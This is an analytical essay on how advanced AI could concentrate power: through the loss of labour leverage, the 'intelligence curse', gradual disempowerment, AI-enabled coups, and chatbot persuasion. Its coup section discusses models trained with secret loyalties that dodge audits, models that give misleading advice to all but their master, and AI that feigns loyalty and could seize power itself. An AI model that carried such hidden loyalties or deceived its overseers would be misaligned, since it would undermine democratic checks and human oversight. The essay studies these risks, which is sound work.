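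A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and permission to be corrupt, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water and fair courts. Which is cheaper depends on how many supporters the leader needs. A billion dollars in bribes gives a thousand supporters a million dollars each, but ten million supporters only a hundred dollars each, and they would probably rather have the clean water. So leaders who need many supporters govern for the public even if they don't care about it.

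Supporters who defect to a rival risk being left out once the rival takes power, and the risk is greater when the coalition is small compared with the selectorate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a leader who only wants to stay in power should choose a small coalition and a large selectorate. A rigged election with universal suffrage provides both, since almost anyone can replace a disloyal supporter.

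Their theory implies that a ruler who can run the tax office and the police with AI systems needs a smaller coalition, so he has more reason to spend on bribes and less reason to spend on public health. The people who remain in the coalition are also less secure, because the ruler may be able to replace them with AI as well as with other people.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008) add taxation and revolution to the theory in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. In their model, a government's spending can't exceed its revenue:

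*R* + *N* × *r* × *f*(*g*) ≥ *p* × *g* + *W* × *z*

The left side is revenue. *N* people pay tax at rate *r* on what they produce, *f*(*g*), which rises with the amount of public goods, *g*. *R*, called free resources in the paper, is revenue that comes in whether or not people work, such as oil income or foreign aid. The right side is spending, where *p* is the price of public goods, *W* is the size of the winning coalition and *z* is the private reward for each member. The leader controls any revenue left after this spending.

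Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, are risky for a dictator because they help people organise a revolt. A dictator who depends on taxes has to accept some of that risk, because isolated and ignorant people produce little. One with a large *R* can suppress these freedoms without losing much revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested this against data on real governments. Under revolutionary pressure, governments with substantial free resources tended to cut public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while those without them tended to provide more public goods and become more democratic.

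Taxes on AI companies would resemble *R*, though the government would have to provide some things in return. Data centres need reliable electricity, and their owners want courts that enforce contracts. But the government could provide both without allowing a free press or educating many people.

Rulers face threats from elites as well as from ordinary people. In a later test of the theory, Smith (2023) found that whether institutions become more or less democratic depends on which group poses the greater danger to the leader. When both are dangerous, the leader has to guess which is worse, and institutions become volatile. Automation might therefore have quite different effects in a country whose president mainly fears his generals than in one whose president mainly fears mass protests.

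Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of democratisation focuses on mass revolt. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith summarise it, society is divided into rich and poor, and the rich may accept democracy when revolution becomes a serious threat. They could instead promise to share their wealth, but the poor would have little reason to believe them once the threat had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise more credible.

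Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rulers would lose 100 in a revolt and 20 by making a concession. If the chance of revolt is 0.3, refusing to concede carries an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, so they concede. If the chance is 0.1, the expected loss is only 10, so they refuse. Conceding is the smaller loss whenever the chance of revolt is above 0.2.

AI could alter all three numbers. Better surveillance could make a revolt less likely. Automation could reduce the rulers' losses from one, because factories would keep running while people protested. If the rulers stood to lose only 50, even a 0.3 chance of revolt would not justify a concession of 20. But the wealth from AI could also make concessions cheaper. If buying people off cost only 5, the rulers would do it even when the chance of revolt was 0.1. This applies much more to giving people money than to giving them votes. A ruler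 with an enormous income from AI could easily afford free housing for everyone but could still lose power in a fair election.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith object that Acemoglu and Robinson don't consider that rulers might buy off only some of the poor, and that they treat revolution as an outside shock rather than something people plan. The first objection makes the outlook worse for people whose work AI does, because a government that could identify the few hundred people capable of organising a revolt could pay or arrest them and give everyone else nothing.

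### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that states and companies look after people because they get something back, either money or help in holding on to power. Once AI is better and cheaper at almost all work, they will earn more by spending money on data centres than on schools. The name comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries with plenty of oil or minerals to be poorer and worse governed than expected.

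Drago and Laine expect companies to automate from the bottom up. A firm would first hire fewer juniors, which is easier than sacking anyone, then use a bad quarter as an excuse for layoffs, and eventually automate its managers too. They admit that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical bosses could slow this down, and they describe the last stage, in which a firm has no human employees, as their most speculative.

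Their argument about talent has received less attention, but it may matter as much for the concentration of power. At present a billionaire can't simply buy brilliant work, because good people are scarce and hard to recognise, and many care more about their subject than about money. This lets outsiders challenge those already in power, for example by founding a company that beats a much richer one. If anyone with enough money could run a thousand copies of the best AI researcher, existing wealth would be much harder to challenge. Drago and Laine worry that social rank could then become permanent, with people owing their position to what a relative did before AI took over.

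They also use an example much older than oil, the shift from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so power went to the small elite who could afford them. Iron was plentiful enough to equip armies of foot soldiers, and power spread out again. It's unclear which metal AI resembles. Open-weight models are like iron because anyone can copy them, but the compute needed to run millions of copies is expensive, which makes it more like bronze.

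The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho reaches similar conclusions in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He observes that advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolution after industrialisation. If elites no longer needed or feared workers, he argues, they would have reason to dismantle public education and no reason to support a basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome bad enough to deserve attention, whereas Drago and Laine call the outcome they predict the default. Carvalho's description is easier to defend, because Drago and Laine show only that an incentive would change, and governments often keep programmes that bring them no money. Drago and Laine acknowledge this, but reply that governments tend to follow their incentives in the long run.

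### Disempowerment without a villain

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose leverage even if nobody seeks power. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. A government department that keeps its human staff looks slow and expensive. Each decision to replace people with AI is reasonable for whoever makes it, but the economy and the state gradually stop depending on people and then have less reason to serve them.

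"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be comfortable but lose influence over what happens, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be easy to miss because most workers could be better off than before even as they became much less important to the economy. For example, if output tripled while labour's share of it fell from 60% to 30%, total wages would rise by half, while total income from capital would grow to more than five times its earlier level.

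Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to correct this by taxing the winners, it would only move the problem. People who used to fund the government through their taxes would depend on it for their income, so it would gain leverage over them as they lost theirs. They make a similar argument about culture. A government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI could also use that power to control what people hear.

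Gradual disempowerment differs somewhat from a few people gaining control, because executives who hand decisions to AI to keep up with their rivals lose power too. By the end of the process, no people might be left in control. Until then, the owners of AI would have much more influence than people who live on wages. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

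In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, just as customers can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. Jedlička therefore expects serious conflict over AI before the technology can do what people fear.

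This criticism is good but somewhat unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of automation. The history of industrialisation supports both sides. People did resist, and Carvalho notes that they got pensions and public healthcare as a result. But they had labour to withhold, and the resistance Jedlička expects would be most effective while people still had it. Expecting automation could also weaken people's position before AI could actually replace them, because Kulveit and colleagues think that firms and students will invest less in skills they expect AI to make worthless.

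### How good is the comparison with oil?

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of these theories, because their governments can get rich without taxing anyone's work. Drago and Laine suggest watching where a state's revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, the Democratic Republic of Congo about a third from mining, and Saudi Arabia 75% from oil. Drago and Laine say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when ordinary countries' revenue looks like that of these three.

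Congo is not a very good test of whether dependence on resources makes a country poor and badly governed. Norway depends on resources to almost the same extent, yet it is among the richest and best-governed countries in the world, while Congo is among the five poorest. Drago and Laine also mention that Congo has $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but unmined minerals don't free a government from taxing its people. In the passage they quote, the World Bank puts more emphasis on war, upheaval and authoritarian rule.

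Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor around 1970, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Between 1995 and 2014, both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as most of the Gulf monarchies did.

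So people who contribute little to the treasury can still get a great deal from it if their rulers are afraid of them. Drago and Laine don't find this reassuring, because a frightened ruler can go back to repression when the danger passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones could make revolt much less frightening. Their reply is convincing about autocracies, but it also means the oil cases support a narrower conclusion than the name "curse" suggests. The outcome in Oman depended on whether people could threaten the ruler, and their value as workers was only one possible source of that threat.

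Political scientists also dispute whether oil causes autocracy. A country may depend on oil because bad government has driven out every other business, in which case autocracy would explain the dependence. Comparing countries before and after they find oil partly avoids this problem. Masi and Ricciuti did so in a 2019 study that Drago and Laine cite, and found that most countries became less democratic after a discovery, but those that already had relatively strong democracies did not. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's result is compatible with some of these doubts, since it concerns what oil-rich rulers do when they face unrest, and oil might make little difference at other times.

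Norway is the usual example of institutions that protected people. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. Its public wealth fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. But Norway has never been close to the situation Drago and Laine describe. About 70% of the government's revenue still comes from elsewhere, and Norwegians still staff the ministries, the courts and the army. Norway's experience shows a good democracy can handle a windfall, which is encouraging for the early stages of automation. No country has tested whether a democracy would survive if it hardly needed its citizens' work.

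AI could be worse than oil in that respect, because it could replace the police. Unlike oil, it also doesn't run out, so rulers would have less reason to develop other industries that employ people.

### How far away are these conditions?

The theories' main condition is that AI does most valuable work without people. By late 2026 this was far from true, and employers in every large economy still depended on human labour. The 60% estimate of labour's share in the US is slightly older, and other estimates are nearer 55%. These estimates are based on different definitions of labour income, so a gap of a few points between them is not evidence that AI has reduced wages.

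AI companies are also still small compared with the economy they are supposed to replace. The entire cloud market brings in $558 billion a year, about 0.5% of world output, and most of that isn't for AI-specific services. This figure leaves out some AI sales, but even several times that revenue would not allow a large government to stop taxing wages. METR also found that people still run the research at Anthropic, where one might expect automation to have gone furthest.

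Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stayed at its present level forever, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about moderate concentration within the historical range. Her worry, like everyone else's in this debate, is about systems that don't exist yet. Matthew Barnett, whose analysis Drago and Laine quote, guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance that they will before 2125. He calls the first guess somewhat optimistic.

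Employment figures may not give much warning. If Drago and Laine are right about how firms automate, the first sign will be fewer jobs for people in their early twenties, and total employment could look healthy for years afterwards. Weak hiring of young people also has many other causes, including high interest rates and earlier overhiring. Kulveit and colleagues would also measure AI's share of GDP and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Those measures would be closer to what the theories describe, because a company can keep all its employees while listening to them less and less.

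### Would people really lose their say?

Even people with no economic value would still have the vote. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies compete hard for their support. This is a serious problem for any theory that power depends mainly on labour. However, pensioners also have savings, and their votes are counted and their pensions paid by human officials who expect to grow old themselves.

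Hadshar suggests that elections could continue but stop mattering. In the future she imagines, party insiders use biased AI systems from big technology companies to pick candidates, who then compete to offer the largest handouts. Voters get richer and are content, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. She points to Russia as a country that holds elections without being democratic. But the elections in her scenario, unlike Russia's, are apparently free. Voters would keep an important power if they could still elect someone who promised to break up the companies. That depends on whether the companies could stop such a candidate from running or being heard.

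A second source of hope is that more people own the AI developers than control them. Many people hold shares through pension funds, so AI profits would go partly to them. A large class of owners with different interests could prevent any one person from taking over. Selectorate theory suggests that leaders in such a society might provide the public goods that owners want, such as secure property, and neglect people who own nothing. But shares are spread much less evenly than labour, which almost every adult can sell. Shares are also easier to confiscate, and people who hold them through a fund rarely have any say in what the company does. Governments could spread ownership further if they were willing to.

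New kinds of work might also appear, as they have after every wave of automation. Carvalho doubts that the pattern will hold. When machines took over physical tasks, people moved into jobs that required more thought, but if AI takes over thinking, there may be no higher-level work left to move into. Carvalho also quotes a milder view from Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who expected in 2023 that AI would lower many people's wages without putting most people out of work. AI has improved a great deal since then, so their warning about wages has held up better than their confidence about AI's limits.

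Some jobs might survive because customers prefer a human being. Drago and Laine grant that parents may well want human teachers, but reply that the state will have no incentive to fund schools. That seems too quick, because parents with money could pay for teachers and parents with votes could demand them. A better reply is that not all jobs give people leverage. If most people worked as teachers, carers and musicians, a general strike would make life miserable, but the power stations and the army would keep operating.

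Slow adoption is perhaps the strongest reason to expect a less dramatic outcome. Offices took years to reorganise around earlier technologies, robots lag behind software, and licensing rules protect many professions. A transition that took 40 years would give several generations of voters the chance to respond, and for much of that time they would have leverage from their labour as well as their votes. But if wages rise at first and collapse only later, as in the model that Kulveit and colleagues show, voters might see no reason to demand new protections when they had the most to bargain with.

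## Could a small group use AI to seize a government?

A coup, in which a small group illegally seizes power, could take away people's say in government much faster than automating their jobs would. AI would only have to replace the people the plotters need, rather than most workers.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argued that AI was more likely to help a small group gain power over everyone else than to fight humanity, as it does in Hollywood films. The most detailed version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Hadshar wrote with Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden. They think a handful of people, or even one person, could use sufficiently advanced AI to seize a government, including that of an established democracy.

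### Why coups have needed so many people

Davidson described two main kinds of coup in an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In a military coup, officers use troops to overthrow the government. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, a head of state removes the checks on his power.

The side with more troops doesn't always win a military coup. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh that treats coups as coordination problems. Few soldiers want to shoot their colleagues or fellow citizens, so most want to be on whichever side is going to win, and each has to guess what the others will do. As long as they all expect the army to defend the government, anyone who rebels can expect arrest, and even an unpopular government is safe. If they come to believe that the plotters have already won, resisting becomes the dangerous choice. Plotters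 have therefore tried to look as if they have already won, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. Their claim becomes more believable the longer nobody objects.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer deciding whether to join a coup would lose 10 points if he ended up on the losing side, and 2 points if he broke his oath, whichever side won. If the coup has a probability *p* of succeeding, he expects to lose 10*p* by staying loyal and 10(1 − *p*) + 2 by joining. He does better by joining once *p* exceeds 0.6, even though he would rather the coup had never happened. If he would lose 8 points by breaking his oath, *p* would have to exceed 0.9.

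In mature democracies, officers tend to take the constitution seriously and expect their colleagues to do the same, so plotters have trouble making a coup look likely to succeed. Forethought says these countries rarely experience even attempted military coups. But in 1973 the Chilean military overthrew Salvador Allende and ended 46 years of democratic rule, even though his coalition's support among voters was growing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that the coalition had won 44% of the vote in congressional elections six months earlier, up from 36% in 1970.

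Plotters also need people to cooperate after they win. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because of widespread discontent.

Executive coups have been a greater danger to democracies in recent years. In an executive coup, an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to give himself more power. No single step is decisive, so people may disagree about when democracy ended. Venezuela had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson named Hungary, as it was in 2025, as perhaps the best recent example of a leader gradually removing checks. Such leaders depend on officials and supporters at every stage, so they have to keep finding justifications those people will accept.

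### The AI that Forethought has in mind

The argument is about AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills that matter for taking power, such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, and that can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that AI was nowhere near this, but said many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. RAND and Centre for Future Generations (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches people at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or possibly earlier, though they stress the uncertainty. AI that can replace an army may come later, because it also needs physical skill.

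Much of the argument's force comes from the number of AI workers that one developer could run. For 2030, Forethought estimates that the number could be equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. The calculation amounts to this:

*workers* = (*C* / *b*) × *h*

Here *C* is the developer's compute in operations per second, *b* is the compute that one copy of the AI needs to do a person's work, and *h* adjusts for working hours. Forethought assumes that AI will be as efficient as the human brain, which it puts at 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Its results imply that *C* is about 10^23. Dividing that by 10^17 gives a million copies, and dividing it by 10^13 gives 10 billion. AI can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so *h* is about 5.

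The estimates range from 5 million to 50 billion workers, and that whole gap comes from uncertainty about the brain. The estimates also depend on the assumption about AI's efficiency. If AI needed 100 times as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the range would fall to between 50,000 and 500 million workers. For comparison, about 20 million people work in research and development worldwide, so the original estimates range from a quarter of that workforce to 2,500 times it. Even 5 million skilled workers would be an enormous number to assign to one task such as hacking.

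A developer could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A copy that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked around the clock would do 30 working days of thinking in a day. This wouldn't increase the total work done, but it would help a plotter whose opponents had only a few days to react.

These are in effect office workers. For physical work, Forethought cites Todd's rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to operate and could cost less than $1 an hour with mass production. Robots would also have to become much more capable to do everything a soldier or factory worker does.

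### What AI would change

Forethought identifies three risk factors: AI workers that are openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

A leader could acquire a loyal AI workforce without planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The head of state argues that they should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which takes priority when the two conflict. Davidson thinks the US Constitution is clearly intended to prevent a president from having unchecked control of an army. But its framers didn't consider robots, and he isn't confident that its text would make such an army illegal.

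Secret loyalties are more useful to someone outside the chain of command, such as a developer's chief executive. If he had replaced his researchers with AI that obeyed him, he could order it to build a secret loyalty into the next model, which could pass the loyalty on to its successors. A whole AI workforce might descend from a few compromised models. Researchers have trained models to have secret loyalties, and *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that outside tests mostly missed them, while checks of the training data reliably caught the doctored examples.

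Exclusive access could come about for good reasons. A developer might keep a model that is very good at hacking or weapons design away from the public, and perhaps from most of its own staff, so that terrorists can't use it. But the chief executive could demand an exception, and a head of state could demand access on national security grounds. Automating AI research would also eliminate the jobs of many employees who now need access to the best models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could acquire state-like capabilities in intelligence and cyberweapons without a state's democratic checks. It adds that power could shift to them without anyone planning it, because governments might come to depend on their systems for critical operations.

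The three risk factors reinforce one another. Openly loyal AI researchers can create secretly loyal models. Exclusive access gives a plotter better advice on getting loyal systems into the army and better technical means of hiding a loyalty from auditors. A secretly loyal model can in turn create exclusive access by giving its best work only to its master and worse help or misleading advice to everyone else.

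Forethought illustrates this with an invented US government project in 2030 that takes over all frontier AI development. Its director replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has it make every future system secretly loyal to him. The military buys those systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director sends robots to surround the White House. The plan works because the government has put all its AI development in one project, and nobody outside it understands the technology well enough to find the hidden loyalties. If the risk factors reinforce one another like this, removing one should also weaken the others. For example, an auditor with a model as good as the director's would have had a much better chance of catching him.

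### Paths to a coup

Forethought describes several ways in which these advantages could lead to a seizure of power. Each would remove a different check.

| Path | What it would require | Check it would remove |
|---|---|---|
| An automated army obeys one leader | Autonomous weapons that replace many soldiers and put one person's orders above the law | Soldiers' refusal of illegal orders |
| An automated army has a secret loyalty | The same automation, and a hidden loyalty that survives military testing | The official chain of command |
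| Someone hacks an automated army | The same automation, and a large advantage in hacking over the defenders | The state's control of its own weapons |
| A group secretly builds its own force | A very large lead in weapons research, and factories that need few workers | The state's superior force, and workers who could expose the plan |
| Officers stage a conventional coup with AI's help | Human plotters, and AI that helps them win over or mislead other officers | Officers' doubts that their colleagues will join |
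| An elected leader dismantles checks with AI's help | Better political strategy than the opposition has, loyal AI in government, or both | Courts, legislators and officials who resist |

Seizing power with an automated army would not require a country to have replaced all its soldiers. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson told AXRP that it might be enough for a tenth of the military's AI systems to obey a plotter if the other nine-tenths did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming weapons to stay out of political disputes could therefore help whoever moved first.

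Loyal machines would also avoid the coordination problem that Singh describes. Plotters have to convince human soldiers that others will join, whereas a robot built to obey one person would obey whether or not others did. Any remaining human soldiers would still have to guess who was winning, and a large robot force under one person's command would strongly influence their guesses.

Gradual backsliding doesn't require military robots. Leaders and their opponents have traditionally fought over each step, and an opposition with worse AI could lose more of those fights. It might also have too little time to respond. To show how rapid technological change could affect decision-making, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines that the past century had produced the same inventions but people had been awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and legislatures already move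 slowly, so a leader who used AI to act faster could complete one step after another before they responded.

### Presidents and chief executives

A president and the chief executive of an AI developer would face different obstacles in using AI to seize power. The chief executive starts with access to the best AI, while the president would have to interfere a great deal in the company's work to get exclusive access. But the president can openly demand AI systems that are loyal to him and claim that he is entitled to them, while the chief executive has to hide what he is doing.

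In the AXRP interview, Davidson explained why that is hard. Someone could invent a better test five years later, run it on a stored copy of the model and discover the secret loyalty. Training records might also reveal the plot. And a general-purpose model probably wouldn't control weapons directly. A modern army might use hundreds of specialised AI systems, so the loyal model would have to help design them in a way that left its master in control, while military contractors checked the designs and looked for foreign interference. Davidson said this might not be possible.

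There are few historical precedents either. Companies have occasionally arranged coups, most famously an American fruit company in one of the "banana republics", but Davidson says these were mostly the work of rich companies in very poor countries. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has used its own weapons to stage one. Arms manufacturers need soldiers to operate their weapons, and a government usually buys from several manufacturers. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, but having several suppliers would remain an obstacle unless one developer's AI designed most of a country's weapons.

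A head of state is therefore a more plausible threat than a chief executive. Such a leader would need automated armed forces and would have to insist on their obedience, but wouldn't need AI with an undetectable loyalty or a large capability lead. Legislators, officers and journalists would also have more opportunity to intervene, because they could see the government buying the weapons and argue about whose orders the weapons should follow.

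### Reasons for doubt

Forethought said in 2025 that AI was still too limited to help significantly with a coup, but argued that people should prepare because the necessary capabilities could arrive quickly. It expects military competition to lead governments to deploy autonomous weapons before the safeguards are ready.

Davidson told AXRP that he expected AI to master strategic planning later than coding and mathematics, since it's much harder to train a model on problems whose answers depend on how a whole society reacts. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving twice as fast is about well-specified tasks, so it provides little evidence about how soon AI could outmanoeuvre a parliament.

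Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked why rivals with equally good AI couldn't use it to stop a coup. Davidson replied that it would be little help against a president who already controlled the robots, because his opponents couldn't install their AI on government hardware and it would have no legal authority to act for a ministry. They could still use it to plan their response, but Davidson thinks advice would count for little against an army. His reply is convincing once the president has his army, but less so while the government is still buying the robots. At that stage, the opposition could use AI to examine the contracts, find flaws in the command structure and argue against both.

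Competition offers better protection against a company. If several developers supplied the armed forces, one developer's secretly loyal systems would face systems without that loyalty. Forethought thinks the danger is much greater with only one frontier developer, but still serious with several.

A plotter also has to trust the AI. Filan argued that a company able to build a model with a secret loyalty should worry that the model is also deceiving the company. If there were a one in twenty chance of this, a chief executive who already has a comfortable life would be foolish to risk giving control of the world to an AI with its own goals.

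Davidson wasn't persuaded, because a company could train a model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests that the model had never seen. He also expects secret loyalties to be possible before AI can plot successfully on its own behalf, because a large AI workforce could spend a long time designing the deception. A company that had already decided its model was safe enough to sell might not think adding a loyalty made it much more dangerous.

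Filan then pointed out that a plotter would probably have to spread his AI through the military faster than he otherwise would, which would make any mistake about its goals more dangerous. Davidson said he hadn't thought of this and that it gave some grounds for hope. How much it helps depends on how cautious the plotters are, and people who already risk prison or death by attempting a coup are unlikely to be especially cautious. Forethought notes that a coup could succeed even with AI that only pretended to be loyal, and that the AI might then take power from the plotter.

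Finally, publicizing the risk of AI-enabled coups might encourage them. A leader who believed his opponents could use AI to seize power might decide to do it first, or put his own allies in charge of AI companies and call it a precaution. Forethought wants to build a broad consensus against such coups while nobody knows who will be in a position to attempt one, since even powerful people then have reason to want protection from the others. It also thinks many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance came up, so early precautions could stop them without having to withstand a determined attack.

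The argument about not knowing who will have the opportunity applies better to most legislators and generals than to a sitting president or the head of the leading AI developer, who can make a fair guess. But those two have the least to learn from a public report, because they have expert staff and the basic idea has been in print since at least 2014. The people who would have to refuse orders or block a weapons purchase are less likely to have thought about the idea.

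### How likely is it?

Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" but believes that countermeasures could make it very low. For one part of the argument, its report cites then-unpublished work by Davidson, who estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three recent years. About three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write coherently, from ChatGPT, so a developer four months ahead could have a huge advantage. The estimate applies only after full automation, which METR's evidence suggests had not happened at Anthropic by October 2026. Even after full automation, the probability of a coup could be far below 40%, because several other things would also have to go wrong.

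On the AXRP podcast, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger from AI, behind AI itself taking over and ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He said he hadn't thought about the comparison with bioterrorism in depth. He reasoned that very few people want to kill everyone, but many want more power, and some of those will control advanced AI.

Davidson was most worried about fairly autocratic countries such as China and Russia, because their leaders have already completed perhaps half the steps of an executive coup. AI could let them cement their power. Forethought wrote its detailed recommendations for democracies, and Davidson admitted that preventing this in autocracies sometimes felt "a bit hopeless" to him. He suggested encouraging other powerful people in those countries to recognise the danger while they still had some influence. Refusing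 to sell advanced AI to autocratic governments might gain time, but he expected China eventually to develop its own and sell it to other autocracies.

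## How far can the owners of chatbots and social media steer opinion?

People who control AI could also gain power without force, by changing what voters believe. The owners of chatbots and social media can do this by choosing which posts people see, having a chatbot argue for a position, or slanting its answers when people ask for advice.

### What an owner can adjust

A social media feed usually relies on an algorithm that scores each post and puts the highest scores at the top. The owner can reorder everybody's feed by changing one number in the scoring formula, without deleting any posts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the score is the chance that a user will like a post plus ten times the chance that he will reply to it. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.1 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.2. An angry political post with a 4% chance of a like and a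 3% chance of a reply scores 0.34, so it appears above the photo. If the owner stops multiplying the chance of a reply by ten, the photo scores 0.11 and the political post 0.07, so the photo appears first.

A chatbot's owner can change how it argues by training it or by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer adds to each conversation and users usually don't see. Training takes time and data, but an employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes because it is ordinary text.

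The owner of a chatbot can slant its advice, for example by influencing which websites it searches before it answers. Slanted advice may be harder to resist than open argument, because people who ask a question have little reason to suspect that anyone is trying to persuade them. A personal agent that handles all of someone's affairs would have many more chances to give slanted advice.

### How persuasive are chatbots?

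*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing an issue by text with one of 19 models. The researchers had told the models which side to argue for. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

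Giving the models personal information added only about 0.4 points, although many people worry about AI that tailors its arguments to each voter. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much compute would add 1.6 points. The later stages of training could matter even more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in those stages were 3.5 points apart.

The more persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o focused on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies. A model instructed to make up facts was no more persuasive. The errors may just be a by-product of making a great many claims.

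Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with people who are unusually good at persuasion. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Three of the experiments measured political attitudes:

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's advantage in points |
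|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They still lost to the AI by about 4 points.

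The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

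In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about politics. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either. A single conversation therefore does little for a campaign unless it takes place shortly before the vote. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, but these experiments didn't test that.

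### Would this help the owners or everyone?

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. The best systems might go to the governments, companies and campaigns with the most money. Even if every campaign could buy the same system, its supplier could decide which positions it argues for. The researchers also suggest that if persuasion became cheap, small charities and grassroots groups could compete with richer rivals.

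Persuasive skill alone will be hard to monopolise, because a modest organisation could copy a method that makes small chatbots more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model to predict which replies would change people's minds. They then had a small open-source chatbot write at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the chatbot's effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the older GPT-4o, a far larger model.

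The main advantage that owners of general-purpose chatbots have over a political campaign is their existing audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to these chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, while a campaign with its own chatbot has to persuade voters to open it.

### Rearranging the feed

Two groups of researchers have tested the effects of changing the feed on X, formerly Twitter.

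*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension they installed used a language model to identify posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party. For a week, the extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others', while control groups kept their normal feeds.

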